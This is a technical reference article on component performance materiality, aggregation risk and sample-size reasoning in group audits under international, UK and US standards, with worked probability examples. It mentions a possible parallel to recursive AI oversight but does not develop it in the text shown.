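# Component materiality and aggregation risk in group audits, with the parallel in recursive AI oversight

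## Group audits and the thresholds auditors work to

When auditors check the accounts of a company with many subsidiaries, they often test each subsidiary separately, using a threshold for the size of error that matters to plan their tests. They set this threshold lower than the group's because errors too small to matter in any single subsidiary can add up to an error that matters in the combined accounts. The older name for the subsidiary's threshold is component materiality. Aggregation risk is the probability that the errors remaining after the audit add up to more than the group's threshold. Recursive oversight of AI, in which AI evaluators each judge part of a task and a higher-level judge relies on their verdicts, raises a similar question about how much error each evaluator may make.

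### Consolidated accounts and the people who audit them

A parent company controls its subsidiaries, usually by owning most of their shares. Each subsidiary keeps its own books, and the parent combines them into consolidated accounts, which present the group as a single business. Australia's standard setter, the AUASB, explains that this involves allowing for differences in reporting periods and removing transactions and balances between members of the group, so that a sale from one subsidiary to another does not count as group revenue.

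An auditor then gives an opinion on whether the consolidated accounts are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference, caused by error or fraud, between what the accounts report and what they should report. The opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB, the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

The main international standard for group audits is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600 (Revised). It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023. The British version, the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *ISA (UK) 600 (Revised September 2022) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), uses the same core definitions.

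The group auditor signs the opinion on the consolidated accounts. A component is a subsidiary, division, branch or other unit at which audit work is planned and done separately. Components need not follow the legal structure. The AUASB notes that the group auditor may treat three subsidiaries as one component if they share a location, managers and systems. A shared service centre that processes transactions for many subsidiaries may itself be a component. The number of components is therefore partly the auditor's choice, and that choice affects the thresholds.

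Component auditors do the audit work at a group's components. They may belong to another office of the group auditor's firm, another firm in the same network, or an unrelated firm. They often know the local law, language and business practices better than the group auditor does. The partner who leads the group audit is still responsible for the whole opinion, and under the international standard the audit report does not mention component auditors unless the law requires it. A component auditor may miss a misstatement, and the group auditor may then miss it too. The IAASB therefore requires the group auditor to supervise the component auditors, review their work, and decide what further testing to do where that work is inadequate.

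### From group materiality down to the component

In a simple example, a group has five subsidiaries with balances of £20 million each, so the consolidated accounts show £100 million. The group auditor starts at the group level.

**Group materiality** is the size of misstatement in the consolidated accounts that could be expected to influence their users. In the example it is £1 million. American auditors use the Supreme Court's test of whether a reasonable investor would have seen a fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. The PCAOB requires auditors to turn that judgment into a specified amount, after considering the company's earnings and other relevant factors. Some items need a lower amount. For instance, readers may care about quite small errors in dealings between the company and its directors because of the conflict of interest.

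**Group performance materiality** is a lower figure that auditors use to plan their tests. If they planned around exactly £1 million, they would have no margin for errors that they fail to find or that the company declines to correct. The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2020), the draft that preceded the current standard, explains that the lower figure is meant to reduce to "an appropriately low level" the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality. Suppose the group auditor chooses £750,000.

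Paragraph 35 of ISA 600 (Revised) requires the group auditor to set **component performance materiality** whenever auditors test figures component by component, and to set it below group performance materiality. Each of the five subsidiaries therefore gets a figure under £750,000, say £400,000.

The extra step is needed because auditors test the group in separate pieces. The AUASB observes that aggregation risk exists in every audit but generally grows with the number of components that auditors test separately, even if the group auditor's own staff do all the testing. *Qualitative considerations for allocating materiality to components in a group audit* (Journal of Accountancy, 2014) likewise applies this reasoning both to one team auditing a single company with two divisions and to many teams auditing subsidiaries from the United States to China.

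The last figure in the sequence is the **clearly trivial** threshold, which governs reporting. Component auditors must tell the group auditor about any misstatement they find at or above it, whether or not the subsidiary has corrected it. The group auditor sets this threshold and may not set it above the amount that is clearly trivial for the group. Nobody needs to keep a running total of smaller misstatements, because the group auditor expects that even together they clearly would not be material. That expectation is also a judgment. In the example, the threshold might be £50,000, and one unreported error of £49,000 in each of the five subsidiaries would come to £245,000. A subsidiary can also contain more than one such error.

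### How far below the group figure

Paragraph 35 sets a maximum for the component figure but no minimum. The IAASB explains in application paragraphs A116 to A123 that the figure may differ between components. It also "need not be an arithmetical portion" of group performance materiality, so the component figures may add up to more than the group's. Dividing £750,000 equally among five subsidiaries would give each £150,000, whereas the £400,000 figures add up to £2 million. The aggregate multiple is the sum of all component thresholds divided by group materiality, which in this case is two.

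With a multiple above one, the group would have £2 million of error only if every subsidiary had an undetected error right at its threshold and all the errors were in the same direction. How likely that is depends on how errors combine.

The more the group's balances are spread across components, the lower each component's figure should ordinarily be. Where one subsidiary makes up most of the group, its figure can be closer to group performance materiality. The auditor also considers what errors to expect, and sets a lower figure where there are unusual or complex transactions, accounting problems peculiar to an industry, or a record of misstatements in earlier audits. The Journal of Accountancy adds to these factors signs that a group is not uniform, such as decentralised systems, diverse product lines and operations under different legal systems.

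If the group holds 30 per cent of a company and reports only its share of the profits, a £100,000 error in that company's profit changes the group's profit by £30,000. The IAASB therefore allows the group auditor to take the ownership percentage into account for such investments.

The component auditor may have input on the component figure. An auditor who knows the subsidiary is well placed to judge where its errors are likely to arise, and the IAASB suggests that the group auditor may disclose group performance materiality so that the two can discuss whether the component figure makes sense. They need to keep talking during the audit because the figure rests partly on a forecast of errors, and a component auditor who finds more or larger misstatements than expected has evidence against that forecast. The PCAOB's rules are more explicit about revision. An auditor who lowers a threshold during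 the audit must consider how that affects the work already planned and change the tests where necessary.

No formula ties these considerations together. Commenters on the 2020 draft asked for guidance or examples, but the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* explains that the board kept worked examples out of the standard because readers might think it was endorsing a particular method. In the five-subsidiary group, figures of £150,000 and £740,000 both satisfy the ceiling, though they imply very different amounts of testing. The requirement to reduce aggregation risk to an appropriately low level separates them, but the board attaches no number to "appropriately low". The group auditor must still record the basis for the figure in the audit file, where an inspector can challenge it.

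### Several components tested as one population

Sometimes the auditor can avoid the split. If all five subsidiaries record their customer debts in one system, under the same controls and with the same risks, the group auditor can pool the debts and test them as a single population. The IAASB says auditors will often use group performance materiality (£750,000 in the example) for such tests, instead of the lower component figure.

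The same audit may combine both approaches. The Journal of Accountancy describes a group whose customer debts sit on one system while each component manages its own inventory. The auditor can test the debts together and the inventory component by component, with a different threshold for each. The article also quotes American technical guidance that there is "no risk of aggregation error" when the auditor tests the consolidated debts as one amount. That is true of aggregation across subsidiaries, but an undetected error in the debts can still combine with one in inventory or tax. For this reason, the international standard directs auditors to use group performance materiality for pooled tests, not the full £1 million.

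### The 2009 standard and the American rules

The earlier international standard, issued in 2009, used a different figure, component materiality. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 600*, which conforms with it, required the group auditor to set this figure for each component that component auditors would audit or review, and to set it below materiality for the group as a whole. The group auditor had only to evaluate whether performance materiality at the component, a separate figure, was appropriate. The old standard also required a full audit of every component that was financially significant to the group. For a component that was significant because of its particular risks, the auditors had to carry out a full audit, an audit of the items affected, or specified procedures aimed at those risks. For components that were not significant on either ground, checking the plausibility of the figures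 at group level could be enough, unless the group auditor judged the total evidence insufficient.

The revised standard drops the category of significant components and has the group auditor direct work to wherever the risks of material misstatement lie. The IAASB changed the name partly so that nobody would confuse the term with the materiality figure for a subsidiary's own audit. Many subsidiaries need such an audit under local law, and that figure is chosen for readers of the subsidiary's accounts. According to the IAASB, regulators had also complained that the standards did not clearly define aggregation risk and that auditors did not understand it well, so the board added a definition.

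In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for audits outside the PCAOB's remit, mostly those of private companies. Its existing group audit rule, AU-C 600, uses two component figures. According to the Journal of Accountancy, component materiality must be below group materiality, and component performance materiality must be below group performance materiality. As under the international rule, the component figures may differ from one another and may add up to more than the group's.

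The AICPA's *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 149* (2025), or SAS 149, replaces AU-C 600 for periods ending on or after 15 December 2026, so it first applies to calendar-year companies in their 2026 audits. The GAO's *PSU No. 101*, a US government list of standards, gives the same date. SAS 149 closely follows the international standard. The Journal of Accountancy's *SAS 149 is coming* explains that it calls for component performance materiality below group performance materiality. SAS 149 also keeps an American option under which the group auditor's report refers to another firm's audit of a component. That firm is then a "referred-to auditor" and is not part of the group audit team.

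Audits of listed companies follow AS 2105, which began as the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010). For each location or business unit, the auditor must set a working figure, which the PCAOB calls tolerable misstatement. This figure must reduce the probability that misstatements add up to a material amount to an appropriately low level, and it must be less than materiality for the accounts as a whole. That ceiling is higher than the one in ISA 600 (Revised), but the purpose is the same.

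| Rule | Figure for each component | Must be below | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 600 (2009) | Component materiality | Group materiality | £1 million |
| ISA 600 (Revised) | Component performance materiality | Group performance materiality | £750,000 |
| AU-C 600 | Component materiality | Group materiality | £1 million |
| AU-C 600 | Component performance materiality | Group performance materiality | £750,000 |
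| SAS 149 | Component performance materiality | Group performance materiality | £750,000 |
| PCAOB AS 2105 | Tolerable misstatement at the location | Group materiality | £1 million |

### Planning for unfound errors and adding up found ones

Auditors set component thresholds while they plan the audit. A lower threshold means more testing, which is meant to limit the errors that go undetected. Evaluation is a separate task at the end of the audit. The group auditor adds up the misstatements that the teams found and the company has not corrected, then compares the total with group materiality. The PCAOB covers planning in AS 2105 and evaluation in AS 2810.

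The difference is easy to miss because an error below a component's threshold sounds like one the component auditor may ignore. Suppose each of the five subsidiaries has overstated its assets by £250,000. Each error is below the component figure of £400,000, but together they total £1.25 million.

If the component auditors find the errors, each must report £250,000 to the group auditor, because the amount is above the clearly trivial level of £50,000. The group auditor adds up the errors, sees that the total exceeds £1 million, and can press for corrections or change the opinion. The £400,000 threshold doesn't affect that total. If the component auditors find nothing, the group auditor receives five clean reports while the accounts are £1.25 million wrong. Adding up the reports cannot reveal these errors, so the protection has to come earlier, from thresholds low enough to make the component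 auditors test more.

The Journal of Accountancy illustrates aggregation risk with a similar case, in which regional components each have a revenue misstatement below their own threshold but the total exceeds group materiality. The component thresholds matter in this case to the extent that the misstatements are still undetected. Once component auditors have found and reported them, the remaining task is to evaluate them.

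Errors that the company declines to correct reduce the allowance for undetected errors. If the known, uncorrected errors total £900,000, another £100,000 of undetected error in the same direction is enough to reach group materiality of £1 million.

The probability calculations in the following sections use the same five subsidiaries and the same £1 million. For simplicity, they leave out the reduction from materiality to performance materiality and compare the component thresholds directly with the £1 million.

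## Why small undetected errors can add up to a material one

Auditors often use monetary-unit sampling to turn a component threshold into a number of tests. They treat each pound of a balance as a separate unit, pick pounds at random, and check the whole invoice, debt or other item that contains each chosen pound. A £10,000 item is therefore ten times as likely to be picked as a £1,000 item. The calculations below are this reference's own unless a source is cited.

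### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose one subsidiary has a balance of £20 million and a threshold of £1 million, and its managers have overstated the balance by exactly £1 million through wholly fictitious items. One pound in 20 is then false, so each random pick has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The chance that k picks all miss it is 0.95^k. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of finding nothing needs 0.95^k to be no more than 0.05, which takes 59 picks. A simple approximation gives 60:

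sample size ≈ 3 × balance ÷ threshold

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 1 ÷ 0.05, rounded up slightly. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it also applies outside auditing. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), for example, uses it to work out how many cases to check when estimating how often a computer system leaves good candidates off a shortlist.

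The shortcut assumes that the auditor expects no errors. The *Financial Audit Manual* of the US government's audit office (GAO, 2026) lists four inputs to the sample size: the value of the population, the confidence level, the misstatement the auditor can tolerate and the misstatement the auditor expects. Expecting some errors makes the sample larger. For a given total misstatement, wholly fictitious items are the hardest to detect. If each faulty item were only half false, faulty items would make up twice as many pounds of the population, and the auditor would be more likely to select one.

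| Threshold at each subsidiary | Items per subsidiary | Items across the group |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 60 | 300 |
| £500,000 | 120 | 600 |
| £400,000 | 150 | 750 |
| £200,000 | 300 | 1,500 |

Halving the threshold doubles the number of items an auditor has to test. An auditor who could test the group's £100 million as one population, to a threshold of £1 million, would need to test only 300 items.

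The extra items make auditors less likely to miss smaller errors. In the earlier example, each of the five subsidiaries had overstated its assets by £250,000, a total of £1.25 million. A component auditor who tests 60 items has a 47% chance of missing such an error. Suppose that each auditor who finds the error has it corrected, but nobody then looks again at the other subsidiaries. There is about a 15% chance that four or five auditors miss the error in their subsidiary, leaving at least £1 million uncorrected. If each auditor tests 150 items, that probability falls to about 0.2%.

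### Full materiality everywhere, or a fifth each

The standards allow a wide range of thresholds, and Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008) examines both ends of it. The article, by Steven Glover, Douglas Prawitt and colleagues, also takes a group of five equal components. At one end, the group auditor gives each component the full group materiality, or a figure just below it. If each component then carries a 5% risk of an undetected material error, the chance that at least one contains such an error is

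1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

The risk for the group is more than four times the 5% risk at each subsidiary, and the article calls it an unacceptably high risk of audit failure.

In the sample-size formula, 5% is the chance of missing a material error that exists, but in the 23% calculation it is the chance that a subsidiary has such an error and that it remains undetected after all the audit work. If each subsidiary had a one-in-five chance of a £1 million error before the audit, a 5% chance of missing it would leave a risk of 1% per subsidiary and about 5% for the group. The 23% figure therefore applies to a group in which every subsidiary still has a 5% risk after the audit.

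One response is to keep the £1 million threshold and accept less risk at each subsidiary. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* similarly divides the total permitted risk equally among systems when it certifies several at once. Cutting the risk at each of the five subsidiaries from 5% to 1% lowers the group risk from 23% to 4.9% and raises each sample from 60 items to about 92. That is fewer than the 150 items needed for a £400,000 threshold, but the sample is designed to catch a single error of £1 million. An auditor who tests 92 items would still miss an error of £250,000 31% of the time, compared with 15% for one who tests 150. The 23% calculation has the same limitation, because it counts only errors that are material on their own.

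At the other end of the range, each of the five subsidiaries gets a fifth of group materiality, £200,000. If no subsidiary has an undetected error above its threshold, the total cannot exceed £1 million, and it reaches that amount only if all five errors are at their limit and run the same way. The group auditor has to test 1,500 items to achieve this. The Journal of Accountancy article describes this as generally over-auditing, because it reduces group-level risk far below what the auditor needs.

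Stewart and Kinney (2013), in *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality*, found that the methods auditors used could fail to meet the audit's objective or could meet it at excessive cost. Choosing a component materiality that avoids both problems requires some view of how errors in different subsidiaries combine.

### How the total grows with the number of components

The five errors of £250,000 add up to £1.25 million only because they all have the same sign. If two of the subsidiaries had understated their assets by that amount instead, the net error would be £250,000.

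Now suppose that each subsidiary in the running example has an undetected error of £200,000, which is equally likely to be an overstatement or an understatement, independently of the others. All five errors point the same way in 2 of the 32 possible outcomes, or about 6% of the time, for a total of £1 million. The net error is £600,000 in 10 outcomes and £200,000 in the other 20. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of its typical distance from zero, is £447,000, which is √5 times the £200,000 error at each subsidiary rather than five times.

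The same result holds for any number of components, n, if their errors are independent, average zero and have the same standard deviation, s. Variances, the squares of standard deviations, add up when errors are independent, so the total error has a variance of ns² and a standard deviation of s√n.

Errors that tend to occur together need an extra term. Let r be the correlation between any two components' errors, where 0 means that the errors have no tendency to move together and 1 means that they always match. Each component now adds a further amount of variance, rs², for each of the other n − 1 components, which gives

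variance of the total = ns²(1 + (n − 1)r)

To turn this into thresholds, suppose the group auditor wants the same confidence at both levels. For example, there should be a 95% chance that each component's error is within its threshold, and a 95% chance that the total is within group materiality. If the errors follow a bell curve, each limit is about two standard deviations from zero. Group materiality must then be √(n(1 + (n − 1)r)) times the component threshold. Adding up the n thresholds and dividing by group materiality gives the aggregate multiple:

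aggregate multiple = √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r))

When r is 0, the multiple is √n. When r is 1, so that the errors share both a sign and a size, the multiple is 1 and the thresholds may add up to no more than group materiality. Between those cases, even a modest correlation has a large effect:

| Correlation between components | 5 components | 20 components | 50 components | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
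| 0 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 7.1 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With any positive correlation r, the multiple cannot exceed 1/√r, because correlated errors behave as if each had two parts, one common to all components and one of its own. As the number of components grows, the separate parts partly cancel, but the common part has the same sign everywhere and so adds up in full.

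If errors are independent, the five subsidiaries can each have a threshold of £447,000. At a correlation of 0.3, the threshold falls to about £302,000, and each auditor has to test about 199 items instead of 134. The £400,000 thresholds used earlier have a multiple of 2, which is justified under the formula only if the correlation is about 0.06 or lower.

The assumed correlation matters even more when a group has more subsidiaries. With the same £100 million spread over 50 subsidiaries of £2 million each, the threshold for each subsidiary could be £141,000 if errors were independent, and the auditors would test about 2,100 items in total. At a correlation of 0.3, each threshold would fall to about £36,000 and the total would rise to about 8,400 items.

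The square-root rule is easy to misuse because it assumes that errors seldom exceed the threshold. If all five subsidiaries had errors equal to the £447,000 threshold, in random directions, the total would exceed £1 million in 12 of the 32 outcomes, or 37.5% of the time. It also assumes that the average error is zero. If each of 50 subsidiaries overstated its assets by £20,000, the total would be £1 million, and random variation around the £20,000 would not reliably cancel it.

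### Why errors run together, and why some cancel

Auditing standards don't give a value for r. The auditor can, however, look for causes that reach several subsidiaries at once.

A misread accounting policy can cause the same error in several subsidiaries. Parents often send their subsidiaries a common set of reporting instructions, and the AUASB warns that inadequate instructions make subsidiaries more likely to apply a policy incorrectly. Suppose the group manual tells subsidiaries to record a sale when goods leave the warehouse, although under their contracts the sale should count only on delivery. Every subsidiary with goods in transit at the year end will then report too much revenue.

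A shared IT system can have the same effect. Groups commonly use a report that sorts customers' debts by age, since old debts are less likely to be paid. If the software resets the age of a debt whenever someone edits the customer's record, old debts will look new, and all the subsidiaries that use the report will set aside too little for bad debts.

Pressure from the parent also tends to push errors in one direction. The AUASB tells group auditors to consider whether component managers face pressure to meet performance measures. If the parent demands 10% profit growth from every component, managers who fall short have reason to record sales early and costs late. Few have reason to understate profit by a similar amount.

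The accounting failures reported at Nidec, a Japanese maker of electric motors, include errors with the same sign in different parts of the group. According to FACTA's *ニデック経営陣が276億円損害賠償訴訟！* (2026), a company committee found nine former officers responsible for failures that included avoided write-downs both at a subsidiary and in the automotive business, though some people at the company and outside experts have questioned its findings. Claims Journal's *Nidec Suing Former Executives Over Accounting Issues* (2026) reports that the company has decided to sue its founder and eight other former executives for damages. When a company avoids a necessary write-down, it overstates an asset, so two such errors add up even if they occur in unrelated businesses.

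Other errors offset one another. One subsidiary may record a January sale in December while another records a December sale in January. A shared service centre may charge £300,000 of costs to the wrong subsidiary, so one reports too little profit and another too much. The group's profit is unaffected, although figures for separate parts of the business may still be wrong.

An auditor has less reason to rely on offsetting than the square-root rule might suggest. GAO explains that monetary-unit sampling works best for overstatements because the auditor picks from amounts the company has recorded. If a subsidiary leaves a £300,000 bill out of its accounts, the sample cannot include it. GAO suggests looking for missing bills by sampling payments made after the year end. Without such a test, a clean sample is little evidence about understatements, and the auditor cannot assume that they will balance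 the overstatements. Some Bayesian models of group audits rule out offsetting altogether by assuming that errors can only be positive.

### Shared errors and shared blind spots

The correlation in the formula is between the errors that remain after the audit. If five subsidiaries make the same mistake, their auditors have five chances to find it, and one discovery can lead to corrections at all five. The AUASB expects the audit team to discuss whether a risk at one component may apply to others.

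Communication of this kind can greatly reduce the risk. In the example of five £250,000 overstatements, there was a 15% chance that at least £1 million survived when the auditors each tested 60 items and didn't share what they found. If a single discovery prompted the group auditor to check all five subsidiaries, the overstatements would survive only if all five auditors missed them, which has a probability of 0.47^5, or about 2%.

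That calculation assumes that the auditors miss errors independently and that they recognise an error when they see one. Both assumptions can fail when the errors come from a misread policy. Component auditors from the same firm may work from the same guidance and misread the policy as the company did. They could then examine hundreds of sales that the company recorded too early and accept every one. A lower threshold would give them more sales to examine, but they would still accept the ones recorded too early. The AUASB makes a related point, that the risk of missing a misstatement depends on both the test and how well the auditor applies it.

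A shared system can spread errors, but it may also let the group auditor pool the subsidiaries. To judge how uniform a control is, the AUASB asks whether the parent designed it centrally, whether the subsidiaries must use it unmodified and whether they run the same software with the same settings. GAO asks similar questions, and also whether local staff can change the controls. The more uniform the system appears, the more reason the auditor has to expect correlated errors, but the easier it is to justify pooling. In the example, pooling takes 300 items, compared with 1,500 if the auditor allows for perfect correlation by giving each subsidiary a fifth of group materiality.

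### Why fraud breaks the independence assumption

Accidental errors may be independent because nobody coordinates them, but in a fraud somebody may coordinate the errors. Suppose the parent's finance director wants an extra £1 million of profit and asks each of the five subsidiaries to invent £200,000 of sales. All five errors have the same sign and size, and each is half the £400,000 threshold. A director who knows roughly where auditors set their thresholds can choose amounts that fall below them.

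Sampling may still expose the scheme if auditors recognise the false sales. With £200,000 of false sales in each £20 million balance and 150 items tested at each subsidiary, the chance that none of the 750 items is a false sale is about 0.05%. But people who commit fraud also forge documents, and if the invoices and delivery notes are good enough that auditors recognise only one false item in ten, the chance that they miss the whole scheme rises to 47%. Cutting every threshold to £200,000 would double the work and still leave a 22% chance of missing it. To do much better, the auditors would need evidence that is harder to forge, such as confirmation obtained directly from customers.

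In a technical note to *Component Materiality for Group Audits*, Glover, Prawitt and colleagues acknowledge that the probability model behind their table of multiples does not explicitly allow for systematic errors, or for individually immaterial errors that add up to a material one. They argue that effective group-level controls and communication between audit teams reduce both risks. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but in a fraud the people who run the group-level controls may override them. Glover and colleagues therefore advise auditors to reconsider component thresholds to the extent that they believe the risk of fraud is heightened.

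## The 2008 table of multiples and the probability model behind it

For a group with five components, an auditor could set each component's threshold at full group materiality, at an equal fifth of it, or anywhere in between. In a 2008 Journal of Accountancy article, Steven Glover, Jonathan Liljegren, Douglas Prawitt and William Messier rejected both extremes and gave auditors a table for choosing a point between them. The auditor looks up the aggregate multiple for the number of components and multiplies group materiality by it. The result, which they call maximum aggregate component materiality (MACM), is the most that all the component thresholds should add up to.

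They wrote the article after inspections and firms' own reviews had found a variety of methods, some "potentially troubling". The standards still contain no formula, and the table has stayed in use. The AICPA illustrated the model in a 2013 guide to group audits, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The full table also appears in *Planning and Materiality in Group Audits Demystified*, the slides for a May 2026 webinar held by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales.

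| Components | Multiple | Square root of the number of components | Each threshold, if equal, for group materiality of £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | £750,000 |
| 3–4 | 2.0 | 1.7–2.0 | £667,000–£500,000 |
| 5–6 | 2.5 | 2.2–2.4 | £500,000–£417,000 |
| 7–9 | 3.0 | 2.6–3.0 | £429,000–£333,000 |
| 10–14 | 3.5 | 3.2–3.7 | £350,000–£250,000 |
| 15–19 | 4.0 | 3.9–4.4 | £267,000–£211,000 |
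| 20–25 | 4.5 | 4.5–5.0 | £225,000–£180,000 |
| 26–30 | 5.0 | 5.1–5.5 | £192,000–£167,000 |
| 31–40 | 5.5 | 5.6–6.3 | £177,000–£138,000 |
| 41–50 | 6.0 | 6.4–7.1 | £146,000–£120,000 |

The first two columns are the published table. The count leaves out insignificant components if they are low-risk and immaterial even when taken together. Glover and colleagues offer the total as an upper bound for setting thresholds or checking the ones that component auditors propose. They say no single "correct" or "optimal" answer exists.

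### How five components get a multiple of 2.5

In the model, a component fails if, after all the audit work, it still contains an undetected error that is material at the component level. The auditor chooses an acceptable probability of failure for each component and an acceptable risk for the group. In their worked example, Glover and colleagues use five components, with a 5% risk for each and a 2% risk for the group.

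If failures are independent, the number of failed components follows the binomial distribution. The probability that exactly j of the five fail is

C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5 − j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j components from five. This gives a 77.4% chance of no failures, 20.4% of one, 2.1% of two and 0.12% of three or more.

The auditor then finds the smallest number of failures that the group has at most a 2% chance of exceeding. That number is two, because the chance of more than one failure is 2.26% and the chance of more than two is 0.12%. Excel's CRITBINOM function finds it in one step. In the Journal of Accountancy's technical note on the model, the function's inputs are 5, 5% and 98%, and its output is 2.

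The last step is to divide the number of components by the permitted number of failures, which gives 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. If two components may fail and their combined errors may not exceed group materiality, each component's threshold can be half of group materiality, so the five thresholds add up to 2.5 times group materiality.

For the five equal subsidiaries in the running example, the total is £2.5 million and each threshold is £500,000. Each auditor tests 120 items, for 600 across the group, under the earlier sample-size formula.

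### Sharing the total among unequal components

Most groups have components of different sizes, so the auditor needs a way to divide the total among them. Glover and colleagues illustrate two methods with Company 1, a group with revenue of $200 million across five components. Group materiality is $1 million, so the total to divide is $2.5 million.

Under proportional sharing, a component with 10% of the revenue gets 10% of the total. Under square-root weighting, the auditor takes the square root of each component's revenue, divides it by the sum of all the square roots, and multiplies the result by the total.

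| Component's revenue | Threshold, proportional | Threshold, square-root |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $750,000 | $623,000 |
| $50 million | $625,000 | $569,000 |
| $40 million | $500,000 | $509,000 |
| $30 million | $375,000 | $440,000 |
| $20 million | $250,000 | $360,000 |

The largest component has three times the revenue of the smallest, but under square-root weighting its threshold is only 1.7 times as high. The auditor uses either set of figures as a starting point and adjusts it for the risks at each component.

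When components differ greatly in size, both methods can set the largest components' thresholds too high. Glover and colleagues therefore add two limits. Every component's threshold must be below group materiality, and the combined thresholds of the largest few components should not exceed group materiality times the multiple for that number of components. For example, a group with three large components and 35 small ones has a multiple of 5.5, but the thresholds of the three large ones should total no more than twice group materiality, because the multiple for three components is 2. Without this limit, the small components would raise the total available, and the increase would go to the large ones because they hold most of the balances.

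Both limits matter in their other example, Company 2, where the limit for the three largest components together is twice group materiality, or $5.3 million. Proportional sharing would give the three $6.25 million, and the largest would get more than group materiality on its own. Square-root weighting would give them about $5.52 million, which is closer but still over the limit.

ICAEW's *Materiality in the Audit of Financial Statements*, a guide to the earlier standard, contains a similar case. Group materiality is £200,000 and seven components are in scope. The audit firm's policy caps the sum of the component thresholds at three times group materiality, or £600,000, which matches the table's multiple for seven components. The largest component holds 34% of the relevant net assets, so its proportional share would be £204,000, but the auditors reduce this to £184,000. They also lower the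 threshold for a newly acquired subsidiary from £66,000 to £60,000 and raise the one for a long-standing subsidiary from £66,000 to £80,000. The seven thresholds total £591,000.

### Why square-root weighting saves work

Glover and colleagues present square-root weighting as one possible technique and don't derive it. The sample-size formula supports it. Under that formula, a component with balance B and threshold T needs about 3B ÷ T items. The auditor wants the smallest total sample for a fixed sum of thresholds, and square-root weighting achieves this.

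Raising one component's threshold slightly reduces its sample by about 3B ÷ T² items for each pound added. To keep the sum of the thresholds fixed, the auditor must lower another component's threshold by the same amount, and that component's sample grows at its own rate of 3B ÷ T². If the two rates differ, moving some of the threshold to the component with the higher rate reduces the total sample. The total sample is therefore smallest when B ÷ T² is the same for every component, so each threshold is proportional to the square root of the component's balance.

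With revenue as the balance to be tested, square-root weighting requires 1,160 items for Company 1, while proportional sharing and equal thresholds for all five components each require 1,200. Under this formula, equal and proportional sharing always require the same number of items, and square-root weighting requires fewer unless the components are all the same size.

Square-root weighting reduces the total sample by more when the components are more unequal. Suppose the running example's £100 million consisted of one subsidiary with £64 million and four with £9 million each. Sharing £2.5 million proportionally would require a sample of 600 items, compared with 480 under square-root weighting. Proportional sharing would also give the large subsidiary a threshold of £1.6 million, well above group materiality. Its square-root share is £1 million, which is still too high. If the auditor cuts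 that to £900,000 and gives each small subsidiary £400,000, the total sample rises by only about three items.

This result depends on the formula's assumptions, and it also assumes that every item costs the same to test and that the sum of the thresholds is the right quantity to hold fixed. If errors are independent, their variances add, so arguably the sum of the squared thresholds should be fixed instead. The same reasoning would then make the thresholds proportional to the cube root of the balance, which brings them even closer together.

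Square-root weighting is less practical for very small components because it gives them high thresholds for their size. ICAEW's guide describes a component with a threshold of £100,000, revenue of £150,000 and cost of sales of £120,000. No other figure in the component's accounts reaches the threshold, so audit work at that level is unlikely to find anything significant. The guide suggests setting a lower threshold, doing limited work on the two large figures, or leaving the component out.

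ICAEW's webinar slides could also mislead auditors by calling the weighting "sum of squares", because the method uses the square roots of revenues. Squaring the revenues would give Company 1's largest component $1 million, the whole of group materiality, and its smallest $111,000.

### Small changes that move the multiple

The multiple of 2.5 for five components is sensitive to small changes in the assumed risks. Under the model, a limit of one failure is too low because the chance of exceeding it is 2.26%, just over the permitted 2%. If the risk at each component is 4% instead of 5%, that chance falls to 1.5%, the limit drops to one failure and the multiple rises to 5. Each component could then have a threshold equal to full group materiality, which the standards forbid. The multiple changes at a component risk of about 4.7%, within the range of 4% to 10% that Glover and colleagues used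 to build the table. Accepting a group risk of 2.3% would have the same effect.

The direction of the change makes sense, because auditors who leave less risk at each component can use higher thresholds. According to the technical note, higher assurance at the components increases the multiple. But the size of the jump comes from counting failures in whole numbers. At a component risk of 5%, the model allows two failures among 12 components, for a multiple of 6, and three failures among 13, for a multiple of 4.3.

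The published table smooths out these jumps. Glover and colleagues describe its entries as somewhat conservative approximations of the model's output that simplify the method and allow for the difficulty of measuring audit risk precisely. For two components, the calculation gives a multiple of 2, or full group materiality each, and the table gives 1.5. For 50 components at 5% risk, the calculation gives 8.3 and the table gives 6.0. But at 10% risk, the calculation for 50 components gives only 5.0, so the table is not conservative for all inputs. The table's entry for five components, 2.5, equals the unrounded output and so has no margin.

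The bands also create a smaller oddity, since dividing a business into more components can raise the threshold for each one. With group materiality of £1 million, the threshold is £333,000 each for nine equal components, but £350,000 each if the same business is split into ten. Under current guidance, thresholds would ordinarily be lower when a group's balances are spread over more components.

The table's entries stay close to the square root of the number of components up to about 25 components, then fall below it. The square root is also the multiple for errors that are independent and average zero, so two quite different calculations give similar answers. Both assume independence, so their agreement is not evidence that component errors are independent. If the correlation between components is 0.1, the earlier formula gives a multiple of 2.9 for 50 components, less than half the table's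 6.0.

If all the components fail together or not at all, the multiple falls to 1. With a 5% risk at each of five components, all five would fail 5% of the time, more than the 2% allowed for the group. The model would therefore have to permit five failures, and 5 ÷ 5 is 1. A partly shared risk can have the same effect. If there is a 2.5% chance that a misread accounting policy makes all five components fail, the multiple is again 1, even if the remaining risks are independent.

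### Errors larger and smaller than the threshold

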